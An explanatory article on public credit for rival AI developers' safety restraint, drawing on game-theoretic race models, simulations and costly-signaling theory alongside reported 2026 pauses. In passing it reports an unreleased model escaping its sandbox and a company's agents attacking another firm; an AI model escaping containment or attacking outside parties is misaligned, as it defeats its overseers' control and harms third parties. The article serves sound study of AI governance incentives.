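# Public credit for rivals' safety restraint as an incentive between AI developers

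## What does it mean to credit a rival for restraint?

A few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These frontier developers compete for staff, customers and capital. They also sometimes show restraint, which means giving something up for the sake of safety, such as by delaying a model's release, halting a training run or turning down paid work. Credit means public recognition, from a competitor or anyone else, that another developer's restraint was real and worthwhile. Credit may encourage developers to show restraint more often. But it may also get the people who give it into trouble with their own side, which would make it rare.

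Credit is easy to confuse with other friendly responses, as two announcements on 30 November 2026 show. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data). The delay would last at least six weeks, and Anthropic would use the time to work on security and alignment, which means making a system behave as people intend (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote that OpenAI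 had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Neither statement credits Anthropic for its delay. The call for limits is agreement, and anyone can agree that AI should slow down without having a view on whether a particular competitor has done so. The remark about September is self-praise. A matching delay would have been imitation, which doesn't require praising the competitor.

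Altman came closer to credit in September, after Amodei had called for a slower pace and promised to give independent evaluators the access of an employee. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply. He expressed agreement when he wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and gave credit when he called the commitment to evaluators "a great idea", though Anthropic had yet to carry it out. "We will do the same" is imitation. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, only expressed agreement when he posted "Dario is right", according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). A developer can also credit a rival for one practice without having a good opinion of the whole company. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, Altman said he did not know whether its AI development was safe, according to *Sam Altman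 Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026).

### What counts as restraint

Restraint is a developer's choice to delay, limit or forgo a model, a training run or a use for safety reasons, despite some loss to itself. A delay caused by late chip deliveries does not count, nor does a safeguard that brings in enough sales to cover its cost.

The costs have been on record for some time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote as researchers at OpenAI, and they counted among the marks of responsible development a willingness to delay a release and to abandon projects that fall short on safety. A company that works this way spends more time and money. It may lose the advantages of arriving first, it may have to sell a product that performs less well, and it may give up some lucrative products altogether.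 Restraint takes five main forms:

- Delayed release: the developer has a finished model and holds it back until tests or safeguards are ready.
- Limited access: only chosen users get the model, or the public gets it with some functions missing.
- Paused training: OpenAI did this in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.
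- Refused use: Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that declines to build a certain kind of facial recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties.
- Added safeguard: their example is a cap on the speed of self-driving cars. Anthropic's evaluators, with desks and badges inside the company, are another.

Some cases are less straightforward. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable successors. In this case, the use the developer refuses is its own. OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed a containment failure, whereas Amodei stressed that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. All of these meet the definition, but a pause after an accident is partly repair work, and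 a rival could fairly ask how much of it deserves praise.

### Who gives credit, and who acts on it

A rival company is the best-informed source of credit because it competes in the same market and knows how much a six-week delay matters. It also has the most to lose by speaking, since a compliment may send recruits and customers to the competitor. A rival's employee or director knows much the same but doesn't speak for the company, and may embarrass it by giving a compliment it never agreed to. Third parties (analysts, journalists, customers, bodies that grade companies on safety) risk little by giving credit, but they usually have little information.

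Third-party credit can still be discriminating. On the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026) reposted Amodei's passage on the delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter, RogerDearnaley, replied that besides the delay, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which is costly too. Reece had been "all in" that year on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but still called Amodei's September essay a good one.

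Praise on its own pays for nothing. It turns into a gain only if someone who believes it then does something the developer cares about, and four audiences are in a position to do so:

- Recruits can choose one employer over another. Amodei puts most weight on them.
- Customers can buy more, or take fright. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported the second reaction to the two companies' pledges to slow down.
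- Investors can reprice a company. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its public offering, by Ortutay's account, and announced the training delay eleven days after its shares began trading.
- Governments can turn one company's practice into a rule for all, which removes the handicap of having gone first. They can also ignore it.

A reputational incentive is a gain or loss that reaches a developer by one of these routes. The same act can help a developer with one audience and hurt it with another.

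### Races to the bottom and to the top

Restraint can need a reward even when developers want safe systems because, as Askell and colleagues argued, each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose several companies are working on similar systems and coming first is worth more than coming second. If one cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been had nobody cut anything, except that all of them are now building riskier systems. This is a race to the bottom, an idea Askell and colleagues took from earlier work by Armstrong and others. It is also a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if all took care, but each believes it is better off not doing so.

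Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. In some markets, latecomers do better because they learn from the leader's mistakes. Drug companies do gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and customers already penalize them for safety failures. AI developers felt these pressures less in 2019, because buyers could not judge how safe a complex model was and much of the harm would fall on people who had not bought it.

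Credit from a rival might help close that first gap. If buyers and recruits cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, it is useful for them to hear from a competitor who can.

In this setting, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, even if it competes for customers in every other respect. Askell and colleagues named five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will do the same, a large shared gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that takes care alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a large shared loss if all cheat. Trust and distrust are both self-reinforcing, because a company has reason to return good faith when it sees it and to stop when it sees bad faith.

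In their paper, they proposed four strategies, the last of which was to give companies incentives to meet high standards. In the blunter accompanying post, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Askell, Brundage and their colleague Jack Clark advised: "Commend those that adhere to safety standards, reproach failures". They meant this to work alongside economic and legal incentives. In terms of the five factors, commendation would mainly reduce the loss to a company that takes care alone, and reproach would reduce the gain from cheating. Commendation from a rival would also show the careful company that the rival had noticed its care.

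A developer could also limit the loss by pausing alone, on its own terms, and resuming if the others do not follow. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends this kind of pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, with staff working on alignment and products in the meantime. Irving doubts that a promise to pause once others have paused is any easier to get than a unilateral pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies tend not to do that. Credit might help here, because a competitor that publicly accepts that a pause is real removes some of that ambiguity, though it may carry on training itself.

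"Race to the top" is the optimistic counterpart to "race to the bottom". Both phrases have a longer history in debates about governments that compete for business, and Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that such competition can raise standards as well as lower them. In AI, "race to the top" has become Anthropic's name for its own strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei defined it as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explained that it means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting market-like forces push everyone else to adopt it, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

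Recruitment is the force Amodei describes in most detail. Many candidates join Anthropic because of a practice it is known for. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in it. Something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

This testimony comes from the person with the most reason to believe it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a motive to cite the practices Anthropic is proud of, so the companies they turn down may come away with a false idea of what recruits care about. His larger objection starts from Amodei's concessions that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic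 is therefore running two races at once and drawing others into both, which is a bad trade-off for anyone who thinks, as Mowshowitz does, that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, also calls the strategy deeply flawed, but counts in its favour that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Safety practices can spread between developers without anyone publicly crediting a rival. A company that loses three good job candidates because it lacks a rival's safety practice can adopt that practice the next month and never mention where it came from. The spread of a practice is therefore evidence for a race to the top, but it does not by itself show that credit contributed.

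### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that public credit makes restraint more rewarding for developers. If so, recruits, customers, investors or governments should treat a developer better when others vouch for its restraint than when nobody vouches for similar restraint. Developers that received credit should also be more willing to show restraint again. It would count against the hypothesis if these audiences did not respond to the credit, or if the praise only drew attention to a delay that customers then held against the developer.

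The other hypothesis is that colleagues, employers and investors treat crediting a rival as disloyalty and punish it, so it stays rare. The strongest evidence would be cases of people who praised a competitor and then lost a post, a promotion or their standing. If the hypothesis is right, praise should also come mostly from people with nothing at stake, and companies should endorse ideas in general terms without naming the competitor. Altman's reply in September, which named Amodei in its first sentence, is slight evidence against the hypothesis, although a chief executive has less to fear from being called disloyal than an engineer does.

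Rivals' silence is weak evidence on its own, because they may have seen little restraint to praise, doubted that it was sincere, or worried about antitrust law. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can talk about safety. The two hypotheses can both be true, since one concerns what credit is worth and the other how much of it there is. Praise from a competitor might be valuable precisely because so few people risk giving it. Both hypotheses would be false if praise turned out to be common, safe and without effect.

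A quick response to a rival's restraint may also have another cause. OpenAI took about a day to promise that it would match Anthropic's evaluators, but Altman also wrote that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. One of the two reasons given in Amodei's September essay was an incident in which OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Both companies may have been reacting to that incident. Separating the effect of credit from the effect of a shared scare would require cases in which similar restraint met with different responses, or some record of what the developer's leaders were considering when they decided.

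## When would credit change what a developer does?

Credit changes a developer's choice only if it is worth more than what the developer gives up by holding back. A small game shows how much that is. Two developers, A and B, each have a new model and must decide whether to hold it back for more safety work or rush it out, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell lists A's benefit first, then B's.

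| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by rushing. Rushing is worth 1 more in either case, so A rushes. B reasons the same way, so they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the two-developer version of the race to the bottom.

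### Credit from an outsider and credit from a rival

Now suppose that an outsider, such as a trusted safety institute, gives credit every time a developer holds back, and that this credit is worth *r* to the developer. Holding back is then worth 3 + *r* against a careful rival and 1 + *r* against one that rushes, while rushing is still worth 4 and 2 respectively. If *r* is greater than 1, holding back is the better choice in both cases, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do.

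Credit from a rival works differently. A developer that is rushing has little reason to draw attention to the other's caution, so suppose that only a rival that has also held back gives credit. Suppose too that a compliment costs its giver *k* in lost recruits or customers. With *r* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.3, the game looks like this:

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4.2, 4.2 | 1, 4 |
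| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If two developers hold back and praise each other, each gets 3 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 4.2. A developer that rushes while its rival holds back gets 4, so neither gains by switching, and mutual restraint is stable as long as both can count on the praise. But mutual rushing is also stable, because a developer that holds back while its rival rushes earns no praise and gets 1 instead of 2.

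A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, then holding back is worth 4.2*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, and rushing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. The threshold is this high because, compared with rushing, A gains only 0.2 by holding back if B does too, but loses 1 if B rushes. The general threshold is 1/(*r* − *k*), so doubling *r* to 3 would lower it to about 37%.

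An outsider's credit of 1.5 is thus enough to end the race, while the same amount from a rival helps only developers that already more or less trust each other. For the same reason, a rival's statement about what it will do can matter more than its praise. Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's evaluators may have done more by raising Anthropic's estimate of *p* than the praise did by adding to *r*.

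### Who pays for the praise?

Each developer gets 4.2 only if both praise each other. But by the time A decides whether to praise B, both have already held back, and A's decision doesn't affect whether B praises A. If B praises A and A says nothing, A gets 4.5. If A praises B and B says nothing, A gets 2.7. If both stay silent, they get 3 each. Either developer always gets 0.3 more by staying silent, so the decision to praise is a second prisoner's dilemma inside the first.

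This is second-order free-riding, which means benefiting from a norm while leaving others to uphold it. If each developer expects the other to stay silent, mutual restraint is again worth only 3 and rushing is worth 4, so both rush. Each ends up losing 2.2 by trying to save 0.3.

One way around this problem is for praise to benefit the developer who gives it. If praising B makes A look fair-minded, and that is worth more than 0.3 to A, then A will praise B out of self-interest. Experiments are a better way than game theory to find out whether this happens.

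Repeated play can also give A a reason to praise B. Suppose A and B both rush in every later round once either rushes or withholds praise. If A withholds praise, it gets 4.5 in that round and 2 in every later one, instead of 4.2 in every round. A gains nothing overall from withholding praise if the next round matters at least 12% as much to it as the current one. The threat of future rushing can also sustain restraint without credit, but only if the next round matters at least half as much as the current one, so credit lets much less patient developers cooperate.

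The threat is odd, however, because it requires a company to rush out a dangerous model when its rival fails to credit its restraint publicly. The race may also have a last round. If both developers know which round that is, they will rush in it regardless, so threatening to rush has no effect in the round before, and by the same reasoning cooperation fails in every earlier round.

The reward for praising B could instead come from somebody else. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund modelled this in 1998 as indirect reciprocity. In their model, people help those with a record of helping others. Helping raises a person's score and refusing lowers it. Cooperation can last if the chance of knowing someone's score is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the developer giving praise loses 0.3 and B gains 1.5, that chance only has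 to exceed 20%.

This theory has two weaknesses when applied to AI developers. The score doesn't depend on why someone refused, so a company that declined to praise a sham pause would lose as much standing as one that was merely grudging. Developers would then have a reason to praise everything. The theory also suits large populations in which the same two people rarely meet again, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and they deal with each other constantly. A theory of repeated dealings probably describes them better.

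### What the credit is worth

The value *r* is the product of the chance that the relevant people see the credit, the chance that they believe it, and the value of what they do if they believe it. Suppose 60% of them see it and half of those believe it. For *r* to reach 1.5, the response of a fully convinced audience would have to be worth 5, which is more than a lone rusher gets in total.

Mutual restraint in the example is also fragile, because it needs *r* to stay above 1.3, and a drop of little more than 13% in any one of the three factors would end it. *k* also has some effect on whether restraint is believable, because a compliment is harder to dismiss when it puts the giver at a disadvantage. Reducing that disadvantage could therefore make the praise less valuable.

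So far, B's good reputation has not reduced A's. That is unrealistic for recruits, the audience Amodei stresses most, because a researcher who joins one developer does not join another. Suppose instead that reputation is a ranking, and a fixed prize *r* goes to whichever developer looks more responsible, or is split if they look the same. Holding back raises A's share from nothing to half if B is careful, and from half to all if B is careless. Restraint now gains A only *r*/2 in either case, so *r* has to exceed 2 before an outsider's ranking stops the race.

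Praise between rivals works much less well. If everything B gains from A's compliment comes out of A's standing, two compliments cancel out, mutual restraint is worth no more than 3, and both developers rush. With the numbers above, mutual restraint fails once the giver loses more than about 13% of *r*, on top of *k*. A ranking also gives each developer a reason to belittle the other's restraint.

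AI companies compete less for government favour, because a minister who comes to trust one company may trust the whole industry more. Praise from rivals should be most likely to work with audiences like this, who can think better of one company without thinking worse of another.

### Rewards and promises in a simulated race

The free-riding problem also appears in a fuller model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). In it, 100 developers race in pairs for about 100 rounds to dominate some field with AI. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, at a cost of 1, or skips them and moves faster. Each pair shares an income of 4 per round, and the prize for finishing first is 10,000. A developer that has skipped precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its own winnings. Developers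 tend to copy whichever strategies do best.

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. Above 78%, developers choose safety without any encouragement. Below 33%, cutting corners is better even for the group as a whole. The dilemma arises between 33% and 78%, where everyone would do better if all were safe, but those who cut corners win and others copy them.

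Han and colleagues tried adding developers that start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move, a standard strategy for sustaining cooperation in repeated games. Adding them made no difference, because a developer that always cuts corners still beats a safe one to the prize, which is worth far more than everything earned along the way. Repeated dealings are therefore less likely to sustain cooperation if one final prize is worth more than everything else the developers gain from them.

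They then introduced safe developers that slow themselves down to speed up other safe developers. These rewarders always do worse than safe developers that accept the help and give none, which is second-order free-riding again. Rewarders stay rare, but they are useful because they can displace corner-cutters. Corner-cutters displace the safe developers that give no rewards, rewarders can displace the corner-cutters, and the safe free-riders then displace the rewarders. Rewards improve matters only if they speed up the receiver more than they slow the giver. If a reward adds 3 to the receiver's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, Han and colleagues' formula implies that rewarders can compete with corner-cutters once the risk of disaster passes 44%, rather than the 78% needed without rewards.

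Punishment here means accepting some loss to slow down a developer that cuts corners. It worked at least as well as reward in most of the dilemma range, and it worked even when the punisher's loss was large. When both strategies were available, punishers did better than rewarders. But powerful punishment that involved little loss for the punisher also suppressed risk-taking where the risk was worth taking, so Han and colleagues consider rewards the safer choice when the level of danger is unknown.

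Han and colleagues had in mind rewards like shared knowledge and staff, not praise, and they left reputation to future work. Praise that brought in recruits would have a similar effect, though, and the receiver could easily gain several times what the giver gave up. But it would also speed up a developer that was being rewarded for slowing down.

In a sequel, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let developers make a pledge before the race. A pledge to take precautions takes effect only if both developers accept it, and anyone who declines can cut corners without penalty. If a developer signs and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down. Some developers keep their word but leave the burden of punishing cheats to others, and Han and colleagues call them second-order free-riders.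 Even so, pledges backed by sanctions produced more safe behaviour in the dilemma range than punishment alone, without suppressing risk-taking where it was beneficial.

In the two-developer game, if both sign the pledge and breaking it carries a penalty of more than 1, a developer gets less by cheating than the 3 it gets by keeping the pledge. If it refuses to sign, both developers rush and it gets 2. This result depends on the penalty, and AI developers' voluntary commitments carry no legal penalty of their own. The penalty would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from losing a good reputation that is worth more than 1.

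### When rushing endangers everyone

The game above mostly leaves out catastrophe, and some people doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all. A LessWrong post called *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own probability of doom into interactive models. Chief executives' statements also hint that the race may not be one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, though neither risked anything by saying so. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that knew its competitors would pause would rush.

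Suppose each developer loses *d* from the danger created when either or both of them rush. If its rival holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and 4 − *d* by rushing, so it holds back if *d* is more than 1. If its rival rushes, A gets 1 − *d* by holding back and 2 − *d* by rushing. It loses *d* either way, so it rushes for the higher payoff.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains the same result in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. The risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff but cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so it doesn't deter any of them, no matter how large it is.

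In the two-developer game, though, the danger cancels out completely only if the rival is certain to rush. Otherwise it adds to the effect of a rival's credit, and A should hold back if *p* is above 1/(*r* − *k* + *d*). A danger of 1.2 with no credit again gives a threshold of 83%, and adding the earlier credit lowers it to 42%. Credit from rivals may therefore be most useful between developers that already fear the danger.

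High danger can itself lead the leader to slow down for a while, if its pause makes everyone safer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Disaster can strike only when the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety knowledge, and it ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better to race. If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the game with rival credit. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by easing off temporarily even if its rival never does.

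In one of their examples, which falls in the middle range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. It would earn 0.3448, about 1.5% more, if it raced throughout. The difference is small enough that modest credit from outsiders might make the slowdown worthwhile.

The example also shows that a rival that doesn't slow down immediately isn't necessarily taking advantage. Under the pacing strategy, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and once they are level, both slow down. Pacing works less well if firms can hide their progress. When firms can see each other's models only on release, a longer delay between building and release lets a firm that cheats gain a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible to sustain.

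### Does one developer's restraint slow the others?

If a developer's restraint makes rivals slow down, the developer benefits even without public credit. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are fairly optimistic about this. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely. But with more firms, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

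According to the same account, if a company can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down in response, which can leave all the companies better off. A rival's acknowledgement could help make the commitment convincing, even if it brought the careful company no customers or recruits.

A reward paid in resources could backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of the money on safety, but above that number the effect on risk reverses. This result concerns resources across the industry, not a bonus for one careful company. Still, capital that investors give a developer as a reward for restraint would also fund faster development.

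Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one lab slowing down first. In the paper's model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit stretches this to 69 months and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab follows the rule, the others slow down part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. With some kinds of prize, the others may not slow down in response.

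Gan's figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risks, but they give a sense of the incentive to race that credit would have to overcome. Impatience and disregard for the risk to other labs would alone lead a lab to refuse a month's delay unless it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0075. At racing speed, a month's delay lowers it by 0.083, about eleven times as much, and the labs still refuse. Gan attributes the difference to the contest for first place. This result is partly assumed, because Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes labs race at the assumed speed. If it is roughly right, a little goodwill from public credit will not be enough to make a lab delay.

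Credit offsets the gain from speed only if it is given for the delay itself. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because every lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Praise for audits or safety budgets may produce more audits and bigger budgets, but it doesn't offset that gain either.

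### Waiting for a rival to go first

A developer may also delay for reasons that deserve no credit. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. An early release wins a larger market share. It also reveals whether the system is safe, and because the two systems have similar foundations, the rival learns something about the safety of its own. A firm can withdraw a system that proves dangerous, but it bears only part of the harm.

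If private testing is very accurate, the firms learn nothing extra from a release, and the race for market share can push both into releasing too early. If testing is poor and the systems are closely alike, one or both firms can hold back, each hoping the other will release first and reveal the dangers, even though their combined profits would be higher if both released. In the model, as the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, until the risk is so high that neither would release early even if they were cooperating.

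In the two-developer game, this kind of learning would raise the payoff for holding back alone. If that payoff rose from 1 to 2.5, for example, A would want to hold back whenever B rushed, and the two would compete to go second. Credit for delay would then reward a company for letting its rival go first and learning from the result. Choi and colleagues do not study this effect, because they count only profit and liability in the firms' payoffs. But the possibility of such learning gives a rival a fair reason to withhold praise, since the developer that held back may have given nothing up.

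### Reputation as trust between rivals

The payoffs in all these models come from prizes, profits, liability and disaster. None of the models includes recruits, customers or officials who think better of a developer for its restraint. *Racing to Ruin* comes closest to including reputation, but only as what one firm believes about the other.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each decide when to stop developing, and stopping is permanent. A firm that stops keeps earning from its existing technology but falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger lasts until both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race always ends, provided the danger eventually outweighs the gain from continuing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop, and that firms take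 time to notice that a rival has stopped.

The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational. With the numbers in the main example and an average delay of two periods before a firm notices a stop, the formulas put the thresholds at roughly 9% and 17%. Below 9%, both firms race until disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17%, two rational firms may still race forever, but the maximum probability of this falls to a quarter of its previous value when the odds that the rival is rational double. Both thresholds are far below the 83% in the two-developer game because disaster in this example is severe, and it is certain if nobody stops.

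Credit could enter such a model by raising that trust. If rivals had acknowledged a developer's earlier pauses, the developer would seem less likely to be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh do not model this, because they fix trust at the outset and let each firm stop only once, so no firm can build a record. This kind of reputation does not depend on customers or recruits, and it need not be a ranking, since both firms can become more trusted at once.

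Credit could also shorten the delay before firms learn of a pause, because a rival that publicly confirms the pause spreads the news sooner. A shorter delay makes stopping first safer, since the other firm will soon know and can follow, but it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until the other has definitely stopped. In the example, when a firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the two can agree to stop together if the average delay is above about 2.3 periods. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and both race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile when the delay is under about 0.6 periods.

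## How can outsiders tell restraint from weakness or marketing?

Praise for delaying a model does a developer little good if people doubt that the developer gave anything up. They often have reason to doubt it, because outsiders can't tell at first why a company is holding a model back. A company that cites safety may have a model that doesn't work yet, too few chips to run it for the public, or a share sale to promote.

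In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used an imaginary job market to explain how actions can reveal what words can't. Education in this market taught people nothing useful, but employers could still sensibly pay graduates more if studying was harder for less able people, because then only the able would find a degree worth the effort. By the same reasoning, a delay shows that a developer is careful only if a careless developer would find it too expensive to copy. An act that meets this condition is called a costly signal, as distinct from cheap talk, which is a statement that is as easy to make when false as when true.

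### When careless developers copy

Suppose a careful developer loses 1 unit of value from a six-week delay and a careless one loses 2, because the careful one values the safety work it gets done in that time. If public credit for delaying is worth 1.5 units, only careful developers will delay, so outsiders can infer from a delay that the developer is careful.

Now suppose that people would give a developer credit worth 2.5 if they were sure it was careful. As careless developers start to copy careful ones' delays, people become less sure that a delay shows care, and the credit shrinks. Copying levels off once a quarter of the careless developers are doing it. Four in five delays are then sincere, so the credit is four-fifths of 2.5, or 2, which equals what a careless developer loses by delaying.

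Credit's use as an incentive therefore conflicts with its use as a sign of which developers are careful. The incentive should be large enough to make careless developers hold back too, but then holding back no longer distinguishes them from careful ones. This may not bother someone who only wants the six weeks, but it matters to recruits and officials, who have to rely on the company to make decisions they will never see.

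A developer whose model isn't ready loses nothing by announcing a delay, so even a little credit gives it a reason to announce one. If there is one such developer for every two careful ones, a third of the announced delays involve no restraint, and credit falls to about 1.7. That is too little to attract careless developers, but careful developers also get less credit for the same sacrifice. Outsiders could solve this part of the problem if they could verify that a delayed model was ready for release.

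### Four ways to pay for a promise

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this reasoning to governments. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public threat or promise that voters will punish them for abandoning. They can also sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which costs money upfront, whatever happens next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these signals differ in when the sender bears the loss and in whether that loss depends on the sender keeping its word. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms.

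Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, which they published in October 2023 with CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, where the paper caused a conflict.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
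| Sunk costs | At the outset | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often bit by bit | No | Continuing to verify AI systems over time |
| Reducible costs | At the outset | Yes, it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investing in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow |

Imbrie and colleagues define a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. That describes tied hands well, but a company bears sunk and installment costs whether or not it backs down. These costs are evidence of sincerity because a company that didn't mean what it said would have had little reason to spend the money.

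Real signals usually combine these mechanisms. When a government builds a military base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 also combines them. Each week without pretraining is an installment cost, and the public announcement ties the company's hands. The researchers it is moving to alignment are arguably a reducible cost, since they make the delay more useful if the company carries it out. Quek points out that a sender may stop incurring installment costs, and may need to tie its hands to be believed. Anthropic could quietly begin pretraining in the third week, and its announcement would deter it only if outsiders were likely to find out.

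Quek also tested how much each mechanism increases belief in a threat. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each person was told about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Compared with a cost of 0, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable at 10 but not at 2, while reducible costs did so even at 2. If this carries over to AI companies, a small sacrifice earns little trust unless it also makes the promise easier to keep. But Quek told people the exact size of the cost, which outsiders rarely know when a company delays a model.

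### Signals that are easy to fake

A signal can also be trustworthy because it is hard to produce without the quality it stands for. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives the example of a gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator, showing agility that a slow gazelle can't fake. By contrast, bright colours warn predators that a frog is poisonous, but some harmless frogs have them too. Rosenstock regards a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two views of the same thing, because both discourage dishonest senders.

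AI companies' ethical principles can be useless for predicting what the companies will do, even if the people who write them are sincere. A company can also mislead without stating anything false, by publicizing a test on which its product did well and leaving out a related one on which it did badly.

Pauses that follow an accident, like OpenAI's in August and September 2026, resemble an apology. Rosenstock describes an earlier model, built with Cailin O'Connor, in which players who had cheated could apologize to signal that they would cooperate in future. Apologies helped cooperation to evolve if the apologizer had to give something up or the apology was hard to fake. The same players also had to meet repeatedly, and some had to be willing to accept apologies even though they might be exploited.

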